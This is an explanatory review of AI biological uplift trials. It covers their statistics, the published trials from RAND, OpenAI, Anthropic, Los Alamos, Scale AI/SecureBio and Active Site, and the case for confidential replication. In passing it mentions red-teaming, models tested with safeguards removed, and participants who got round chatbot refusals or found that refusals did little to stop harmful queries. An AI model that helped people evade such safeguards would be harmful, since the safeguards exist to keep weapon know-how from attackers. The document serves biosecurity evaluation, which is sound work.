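# Confidential replication of AI biological uplift studies by several teams

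## What a biological uplift trial measures and why outsiders can rarely check one

A biological uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on biological tasks, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. This improvement is called uplift. AI companies, government institutes and research contractors run these trials because a chatbot that can explain laboratory procedures could explain them to someone who wants to make a weapon, and the chatbot's exam scores don't show whether it would help a person do the laboratory work. The results inform decisions about which models the public may use and with what restrictions. Much of the detail stays secret, so scientists outside the team that ran a trial can seldom check it. A possible remedy is confidential replication, in which several teams that can keep the details secret rerun or re-examine one another's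 trials.

### How a trial runs

The design comes from medicine, where doctors test a drug by giving it to a random half of their patients. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this sort, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates. The recruits stood in for a novice who wants to make a virus but doesn't know how. Every trial relies on stand-ins because nobody can recruit real attackers.

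An independent statistician then randomly assigned the recruits to two groups, or arms. People in the control arm could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, while network filters blocked AI tools. People in the AI arm had all of that plus the current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Random assignment should roughly balance talent and motivation between the arms, leaving AI access as the only systematic difference. The statistician used random numbers from a public source, with timestamps the team had registered in advance, so outsiders can verify that nobody manipulated the assignment.

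The participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus, including cell culture, cloning and virus production. They received a goal for each task but no protocol. A trial that involves physical lab work like this is a wet-lab trial. In a text-based trial, people only answer questions or write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes a text-based trial that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

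Before the results come in, the team chooses an endpoint, the outcome by which it will judge the trial. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples under coded labels, and the team mixed the samples from both arms so that graders couldn't tell whose work they were grading. The participants knew which arm they were in. In the main analysis, the team counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, because leaving them out could have undone the balance between the arms that random assignment had created.

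A trial's result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, training and tools used to draw out what a model can do. Everyone in the Boston trial had four hours of training in using AI models before being split into groups, yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model. So a poor result in the AI arm can mean that the models couldn't help much or that participants didn't know how to use them well.

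### An example in round numbers

Suppose a team recruits 200 novices and puts 100 in an AI arm and 100 in a control arm. Graders pass 30 people in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm, here 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, so people with AI access succeeded one and a half times as often. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.

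Luck could have produced some of that gap. To see how much, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is here

√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100) ≈ 0.25.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 2.46. Its ends are 1.96 standard errors to either side of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, converted from logarithms back to ratios. If the team repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

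The interval includes 1, so the trial hasn't shown that AI access helps. It also includes 2, so the trial hasn't ruled out that AI access doubles a novice's chances, and anyone deciding on safeguards should probably worry more about that possibility. Intervals from real trials can be far wider. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 for their endpoint, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Small differences in grading can change the measured uplift. If a second grader looked at the same invented samples and rejected 5 of the 30 passes in the AI arm, the risk ratio would drop from 1.5 to 1.25. The result also depends on the statistic used. An odds ratio compares successes with failures in each arm, which gives (30/70) / (20/80) ≈ 1.7 for the original figures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a text-based study, reports that AI access made novices 4.16 times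 more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. The accuracies behind it, roughly 5% and a little over 17%, imply a risk ratio of about 3.4.

### How trials differ from benchmarks and red-teaming

Developers also run cheaper tests on their models, which readers of safety documents can easily mistake for uplift trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sorts biological safety tests into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes one that OpenAI used for its GPT-6.2 models, in which the model predicts which research hypotheses an experiment will support. In red-teaming, people probe a model as an attacker might, adapting as they go, to find out what harmful help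 they can get from it. An uplift trial is a controlled study that measures people, comparing what they can do with the model to what similar people can do without it.

An uplift trial needs new participants every time, so it is much harder to repeat than a benchmark. A practitioner interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who run uplift trials, said, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a benchmark of 542 prompts that tests which biological requests a model refuses. It now reruns this benchmark regularly on models from ten developers (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). When OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio delivered preliminary findings within four days (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

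### What developers decide with the results

Most large developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for further assessment or stronger safeguards once a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) found that the biological thresholds of the Forum's members differed only slightly. They all concern whether a model, compared with other available resources, significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. An uplift trial tests almost the same thing, with the control arm representing the other resources.

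Trial results correspond only loosely to these thresholds, though. None of the thresholds defines "significantly" numerically, so someone at the company has to judge whether a risk ratio of 1.5 is enough. The companies also chose different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared against the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI against the tools of 2021, whereas a trial's control group normally uses the internet as it is at the time. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, since a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

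A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model, and a current example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Fable and Mythos as having CB-1 capabilities. It therefore runs real-time classifiers, controls who gets exemptions from them, offers a bounty for finding weaknesses and guards the model's weights against theft. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that they fall short of CB-2. The general public gets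 Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic lists uplift trials among the evidence for such decisions but says it may skip them for models that don't push the frontier. The human-run tests it describes for this model are of a different kind. Experts in red-teaming sessions rated the "uplift" they received on a scale from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each helped by AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic doesn't mention a control arm, a group working without the model, for either test. Seven of nine participants in the planning exercise thought the task impossible without the model, a belief that a control arm could have tested. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, urged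 the company to expand its human-run evaluations and to work with third parties on independent risk assessments.

### Why the details stay secret

Biological trials produce information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. A full account would include the tasks, the participants' conversations with a model whose safeguards were off, and a record of where novices got stuck and what helped them continue. A malicious reader could use it as a guide. A developer may also be testing an unreleased model and may not want competitors to learn what it can do. Where a state body runs the trial or supplies the threat scenario, the choice of tasks can reveal which threats the government fears.

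Some studies are never published. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that they expected this for three of the 16 studies they discussed. Publishing a summary may not help much either. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit basic details: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

Secrecy on this scale removes checks that are routine in other sciences, including peer review of the methods. A referee can ask whether the graders knew which arm a sample came from, or whether the team changed the pass mark. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, but before they learned which participants had been in which arm. Their paper gives the reason, so readers can judge the change for themselves. A system card that covers a whole trial in a few lines doesn't give readers enough information to do that.

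Without the individual results and transcripts, outsiders can't recalculate the ratio, regrade doubtful work or check whether people in the AI arm used the AI. They also can't repeat the trial, because they lack the task descriptions and grading rules. They usually lack the model too, if the developer tested an unreleased version without safeguards.

Some teams do manage to publish. Hong and colleagues did so after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorized publication.

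### Three ways for a second team to check a trial

A second team that works under the same confidentiality rules as the first can access material that outsiders can't, and can then choose among three kinds of check.

In a reanalysis, the second team analyses the first team's records, such as transcripts, grades and measurements, perhaps using different methods, but recruits no new participants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed transcripts from the Boston trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

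In an exact rerun, or direct replication, the second team follows the original protocol as closely as it can. It keeps the same tasks, endpoint and grading rules but uses different participants and staff, and usually a different laboratory.

In an independently designed study, or conceptual replication, a second team investigates the same question but changes nearly everything else, including the tasks, participants and grading.

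A second team needs the first team's records to reanalyze a study and the complete protocol to rerun it exactly. If it designs its own study instead, it may need only a clear statement of the question from the first team. For either a rerun or a new study, it also needs the developer to supply the model, often with the safeguards off.

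## The trials run so far

Researchers first tested whether a chatbot helps people write a better attack plan, which is fairly cheap to test, and later put novices in a laboratory. In some text-based trials, people with AI did far better than people without it, and in others they did about the same. None of the laboratory trials below showed a clear benefit, but most were so small that a large benefit could have gone unnoticed.

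### Two early studies of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study with chatbots that the research organisation RAND began in the summer of 2023. RAND paid for it from donations and its own income. Forty-five researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific played malicious actors in teams of three. The main comparison involved twelve of these teams and four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member. The chatbots kept their safeguards and refused many detailed requests, although RAND gave the teams tips on getting round refusals.

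Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to argue over the highest and lowest scores and then scored everything again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which stays low if either score is low.

The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this big would turn up 64% of the time if chatbots made no difference. The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study can't exclude a moderate improvement, largely because it had only four control teams.

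A team's membership seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and gave both a chatbot. Their plans came last and third from last out of fifteen. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, came first. But only four experts graded its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's biology score also appeared to come much more from careful reading of academic papers than from the chatbot.

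OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan et al., January 2024) tested individuals instead of teams. Its participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that refused less. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI did not find the effect statistically significant.

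If those differences are real, the experts gained more than the students. That would be evidence against the assumption that a chatbot mainly makes up for missing expertise, and it is one reason a result for novices can't substitute for a result for trained biologists. Both studies also used models that are now about three years old.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports much larger effects from several weapon-planning trials of the kind described earlier. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and had substantially fewer critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic published the scores as charts.

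*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the result for Opus 4 was one factor in Anthropic's decision to give that model a stricter safety designation than its predecessors. A comparison between groups of 8 to 10 people therefore helped to determine how the company released a major model. The Future of Life Institute's index locates Anthropic's account of the trial on two pages of a system card. As of July 2025, the index credited none of six other developers with a human uplift trial. OpenAI was one of the six, so its 2024 study evidently didn't count, presumably because the index looked at testing of newer models.

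Anthropic had also run a small pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, though it says the pilot gave no strong evidence either way. It was surprised that everyone did well, including the people without Claude, and took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many people suggest. That may be true, but the tasks were easy, and AI access can't improve results much when the control group already succeeds at nearly everything.

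The evidence for later models is patchier. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports a virology uplift trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 of the available marks. The highest average, 0.68, was for a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview". The label suggests that the model worked largely by itself, and if so, the difference between the two scores isn't uplift in the usual sense. The summary also says that people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that the newer model helped more, which is useful to a developer tracking progress, but it doesn't show how either model compares with the internet. As the previous section noted, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 mentions no control arm for its human-run tests.

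### A trial with answer keys

A plan for an attack has no answer key, so its score depends on who grades it. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, with colleagues from Oxford and Berkeley, avoided much of this problem by using eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks. Some questions came from public benchmarks and others were private.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences in ability largely cancel out. Another 47 people had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and most did one longer task under a single condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding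 tasks. Those with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

The main result was the odds ratio of 4.16 mentioned earlier (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a large effect, and the whole interval is well above 1. The models' safeguards evidently did little to prevent it, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful purposes.

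Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the conditions favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. A fair comparison would give both groups equal time.

The trial may have understated what the models could do. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people were failing to draw out or trust answers that the models could supply. On one long virology task, every participant received the published paper containing the key method, which helped the control group most because finding the paper would have been a large part of the work. On the other hand, participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the benchmark questions online, and the written part is based on only ten people.

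### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The laboratory's internal research fund paid for the pilot, and OpenAI supplied the model and technical help. Ten employees who had never done wet-lab work attempted a three-day cloning and protein-production task in harmless bacteria. Five, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

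On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. The risk ratio is 3, but this is very weak evidence, because a split at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 26% of the time if o1 made no difference.

The ratio also depends on what counts as success. Participants who failed could try again, and after two attempts there were four successes against three, a ratio of 1.33. The researchers then tested whether the samples actually contained the protein, which is the criterion for success in their methods section. By that standard, there were three successes against two after two attempts, a ratio of 1.5, and two against one on first attempts alone, a ratio of 2. The ratio for the same ten people therefore ranges from 1.33 to 3. Readers can see this because the paper includes every participant's results,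 but they would have no way to notice it if a team published only its favourite ratio.

Staff at Los Alamos also helped participants who got stuck, so that everyone would complete as much of the task as possible. This was sensible in a pilot meant for learning how to run such a study, but it means the control group's success shows what novices can do with the internet and expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues found the task too easy for measuring uplift, much as Anthropic had with its own pilot.

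They also argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim at formal hypothesis tests at all, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. Instead, they want researchers to record closely how novices use a model and where they go wrong. While preparing the pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a success rate would not have revealed. But a developer deciding whether a model gives "significant" help needs some estimate of how much it helps, and description alone doesn't provide one. Romero-Severson and colleagues do favour running one or more large trials, possibly through a consortium, and using the lessons to design tests that are cheap to repeat on each new model.

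The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes its work in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Hong and colleagues cite that report, along with the Los Alamos and Anthropic pilots, as examples of hands-on studies that were very small, short or both.

The research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Boston, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory, or 156 hours in total.

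Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had less statistical power than planned, and its main result is compatible with AI access either hindering people or helping them substantially.

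Results for the individual tasks are based on more successes. The AI arm had higher success rates than the control arm in cell culture (69% against 55%), virus production (18% against 12%) and a later measurement task (10% against 7%), but a lower rate in cloning (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The cell culture difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 62.5%), but leaving out the other 25 loses some of the benefit of random assignment, and the team didn't adjust for testing several tasks. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

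Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model treats the effects of AI access on different tasks as related but not identical, so data from tasks with many successes help estimate the effect on tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 85%.

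The figure of 1.42 is probably the best single summary of the laboratory evidence, but the team chose this analysis after collecting the data. Alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The figure also concerns success at one task, whereas making a virus requires success at all of them.

Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people pass through successive steps and a small early lead carries over into later ones. The results still suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, even if it didn't clearly help them finish.

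Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These trials all used older models. The newest in the Boston trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in its last weeks, in August 2025. Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the method as AI changes. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, says its author is assembling a small team to build capacity for larger laboratory studies. Neither group has to rerun the Boston trial exactly, and a study with newer models wouldn't be an exact rerun anyway.

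### The trials side by side

The table lists the trials that have a known control arm and enough published detail to compare. The intervals for RAND and Los Alamos are based on their published scores and counts, and they are rough because the groups are small.

| Trial | Run by; paid for by | Participants | Control arm | Model access | Task | Grading | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
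| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | RAND; donations and own income | 12 teams of 3 researchers | 4 teams, internet only | Two 2023 chatbots, safeguards on | Attack plan, 7 weeks | 8 experts, 9-point scale | 0.22 points lower with AI (−1.2 to +0.8) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | 50 PhD biologists, 50 students | Internet only | GPT-4; research version for experts | Written tasks on threat creation | 10-point scales | Accuracy +0.88 (experts), +0.25 (students); not significant |
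| Anthropic, laboratory pilot, 2024 | Anthropic | 8 people | Internet only | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory protocols | Not described | No uplift seen |
| Anthropic, planning trials, 2025 | Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 contracted participants | Basic internet resources | Claude, safeguards removed | Weapon acquisition plan, up to 2 days | Deloitte, detailed rubric | Much higher scores with Claude 4 models; shown in charts |
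| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Los Alamos; internal research fund | 10 employees new to wet-lab work | 5 people, internet only | OpenAI's o1 | Cloning and protein production, 3 days | Daily pass/fail checks; protein test | First attempt 3/5 against 1/5; risk ratio 3 (0.45 to 20) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Scale AI, SecureBio | 57 novices in two groups | Internet only | Several 2025 models, safeguards on | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks | Benchmark scoring | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
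| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Active Site; Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | 153 novices | 76 people, internet only | Models from three developers, safety classifiers off | Cell culture, cloning and virus production, 8 weeks | Blinded laboratory measurements | 5.2% against 6.6%; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62); pooled 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

These trials all test whether AI helps more than the internet, but they differ in nearly everything else, and none is an exact replication of another. At best, some pairs loosely count as independently designed studies of the same question.

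RAND's study and Anthropic's planning trials are the closest match among the text-based trials. Anthropic describes RAND's 2023 experiment as similar in design to its own and presents its newer results as an update because models had improved a great deal since then. Better models could plausibly explain the difference in results, but so could differences between the trials. RAND's teams had seven weeks and faced refusals, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model with its safeguards off. The graders and scoring rules also differed. Rerunning RAND's protocol with a newer model, and again with the safeguards off, could begin to separate these explanations.

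In both small laboratory pilots, novices without AI did surprisingly well on basic tasks. The Boston trial used harder tasks and offered no expert help, and few people in either arm finished. It grew partly out of Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was following up the pilot by co-sponsoring a larger study with Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, a description that fits the Boston trial.

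The teams aren't entirely separate either. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the Boston trial. SecureBio's Jasper Götting co-wrote *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and sat on the Boston trial's three-person adjudication committee. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't suggest that anyone biased a result, but it means that two trials from different organisations may share assumptions about what a good task or a realistic novice looks like.

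### Why text-based and laboratory results differ

The gap between text-based and laboratory results is easiest to see in the two trials published in February 2026. They used similar generations of models, so a newer model can't be the main explanation. Success rates without AI were also similar. Novices gave correct answers about 5% of the time in the text-based trial and completed the core laboratory sequence 6.6% of the time in Boston. With AI, the rate of correct answers more than tripled, while the laboratory completion rate didn't rise.

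*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, argues that the trials measured different things. On this view, the models are already strong at recalling facts, reasoning and designing protocols, but handling equipment and cells still depends on skills people learn by watching and doing. If so, the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The participants' fondness for YouTube fits this account, since video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

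The results for individual tasks fit less well with the explanation that AI mainly helped with thinking and not with handwork. The AI arm had its clearest advantage in cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. It had no advantage in cloning, where participants had to analyse sequences and choose materials, work that a chatbot could in principle do. Hong and colleagues report that the models often got these details wrong, in line with the later reanalysis of the transcripts. So the weak laboratory result seems to come at least partly from poor answers, or from novices who couldn't recognise them, and better models might fix that without novices gaining any manual skill.

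The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Converted to a risk ratio, the interval from the text-based trial is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, while the pooled laboratory interval is 0.74 to 2.62. The two overlap slightly, but this is weak evidence because one ratio is based on correct answers and the other on completed laboratory tasks. More importantly, the laboratory evidence is imprecise. It makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on a typical task unlikely, but a doubling of a novice's chances is well within the laboratory interval.

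Text-based studies do not reliably find large effects. RAND and OpenAI ran text-based studies that found no significant difference. Attributing the gap between text-based and laboratory results purely to the laboratory setting would require explaining those findings by the age of the models, refusals or small samples, and each of those explanations could also apply to some of the laboratory trials. A much better test of where the benefit is lost would give the same people the same model and score both their written plans and their laboratory work.

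The answer matters because developers can run text-based trials far more often than laboratory ones. Text-based trials give early warning if good written answers reliably lead to laboratory success once models and users improve. Otherwise, a developer that relies on these trials will overestimate the risk from novices. Anthropic takes a middle position, calling its planning trials imperfect proxies but saying they make the danger more plausible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and adds that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows.

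That last point limits what even a perfect novice trial could settle. Someone might use AI to design an experiment and then pass it to trained staff or to a cloud laboratory, which uses automated equipment to run experiments for remote customers. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that most of the physical barriers in the Boston trial would then disappear, and the larger text-based effect would be the more relevant one. None of the trials in the table tested that route.

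## Making participants, control groups, tasks and grading comparable

If uplift depends on how much the user already knows, two teams could test the same model on the same tasks and get different results because they recruited different people. Results can also differ because of what the control group may use, how the model is set up, what counts as success and who grades the work. Unless a second team knows these choices, it can't tell whether a different result comes from an error in the first trial or from a difference in design.

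### Novices and experts

Studies have used "novice" for quite different people. Novices in the Los Alamos pilot included employees of a national laboratory, while those in part of the text-based trial by Scale AI and SecureBio included people from English and philosophy. Active Site's Boston trial accepted people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience, and half the participants studied biological sciences. "Expert" is defined just as loosely. OpenAI's experts had PhDs in biology, but many biologists with PhDs have never worked with viruses, and Anthropic's higher threshold concerns rare specialists.

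The biology students in Boston had done little laboratory work. On the 30-point scale Hong and colleagues used to measure prior experience, the control arm averaged 4.4 and the AI arm 5.0, and about half of those points came from pipetting. Many participants would still have known the vocabulary, which could help someone in the control arm search a textbook, or someone in the AI arm ask a better question or notice a wrong answer. It is therefore unclear whether this knowledge raises or lowers the risk ratio. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience changed the effect of AI access on cell culture, though their estimate was too imprecise to exclude a large difference.

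General reasoning ability was more clearly associated with success. Participants who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115 (population mean 100, standard deviation 15). Each additional standard deviation was associated with roughly 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. A second team that followed the same protocol but recruited people of average reasoning ability should therefore expect fewer successes in both arms.

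*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing participants by both subject expertise and experience with AI, and measuring both before random assignment. Two teams that did this could at least compare similar people, such as those in each trial who had never studied biology.

Motivation is harder to match, because the Boston participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, whereas an attacker may have much stronger reasons to persist. A team could offer bigger rewards for success, but Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives may tempt people in the control group to cheat.

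### The "internet only" control arm

An "internet only" control arm has become harder to define because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a participant can use AI without meaning to. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and the websites of AI providers, using filters on both the network and the laptops they supplied. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a human expert for help.

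A control group with internet access but no AI tools is using an internet that most people no longer use. This is a sensible comparison for a developer that wants to know how much AI in general adds to older tools. If the question is whether releasing one more model would increase the risk, the control group should arguably have the AI tools that anyone can already get. The same model would probably show less uplift against that stronger control group, and both figures would be correct.

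Updating the control arm can hide cumulative gains, which one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.2 over its predecessor. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor would see a modest ratio every time, but after four releases the success rate would have roughly doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which a trial uses to identify an effect, from the baseline, which is a reference point for comparing effects over time. A team could keep the AI-free control arm as a fixed baseline and add a third arm with currently available AI, if it can afford the extra participants.

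Some people in the control arm may use AI in ways the rules forbid. This contamination is a bigger worry here than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. In the Boston exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

A little arithmetic shows how much contamination would matter. If the true risk ratio is R, and a fraction c of the control arm secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit, the trial will on average find approximately

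R / (1 + c(R − 1)).

With a true ratio of 1.5 and 4 cheaters among 76, the formula gives an observed ratio of 1.46, a negligible change. With 30% cheating, it gives 1.30. The formula assumes that cheaters are otherwise like everyone else in the control arm, which may not be true.

This kind of contamination pulls the ratio towards 1, so if AI does help, the model looks safer than it is. The figure of 4 in 76 depends on people admitting they broke a rule. Participants had no access to the study's laptops outside sessions, but the team couldn't fully control what they read at home. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they would monitor AI use and offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants could confess without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. I would treat exclusion as a secondary analysis, since it can unbalance the arms.

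People in the control arm can also benefit from AI by talking to someone in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate rooms. Two trials with the same written definition of "internet only" could still differ if only one let participants from different arms eat lunch together.

### Model access and versions

The trials also differ in whether the AI arm used a model with its safety filters on. Trials with the filters off show what the model could contribute if an attacker got past them, while trials with the filters on test the model and filters together, along with the user's skill at evading them. A difference in results between the two kinds of trial is therefore weak evidence that either team made a mistake.

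*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that most practitioners interviewed wanted participants in a worst-case safety test to have AI training or already be familiar with AI. But if only the AI arm receives training, the lessons may also teach some biology, and the measured uplift will include that benefit. The Boston team avoided this by training everyone before random assignment and using generic examples.

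It's unclear whether more training would have changed the Boston result. Some participants barely used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Heavier use didn't clearly predict success at cell culture, but this doesn't show that training is useless. People who were stuck may have asked for more help, which could hide a real benefit.

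Unlike a drug, an online model may change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about planning an experiment with a publicly available model that could run code and install software tools. The model later began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. Participants in the AI arm no longer have the same kind of AI access if the update reaches only some of them.

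Active Site deliberately added new models during the trial, GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Participants could switch freely between companies' models. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the tokens, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. This setup is realistic, since a real novice would also use the newest models, and it let participants check one model's answer against another's. But the trial measured the effect of a changing mixture of products, so no developer can use the result to determine the uplift from its own model.

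The usual way to keep a model from changing during a trial is for the developer to save a copy, or snapshot, and serve it throughout. A snapshot is only useful for comparison if it includes everything around the model, such as its standing instructions, safety filters and tools, because changing any of these can alter the answers. Paskov and colleagues suggest fixed versions with explicit identifiers, which outside researchers could access through a secure environment without the developer having to release anything sensitive.

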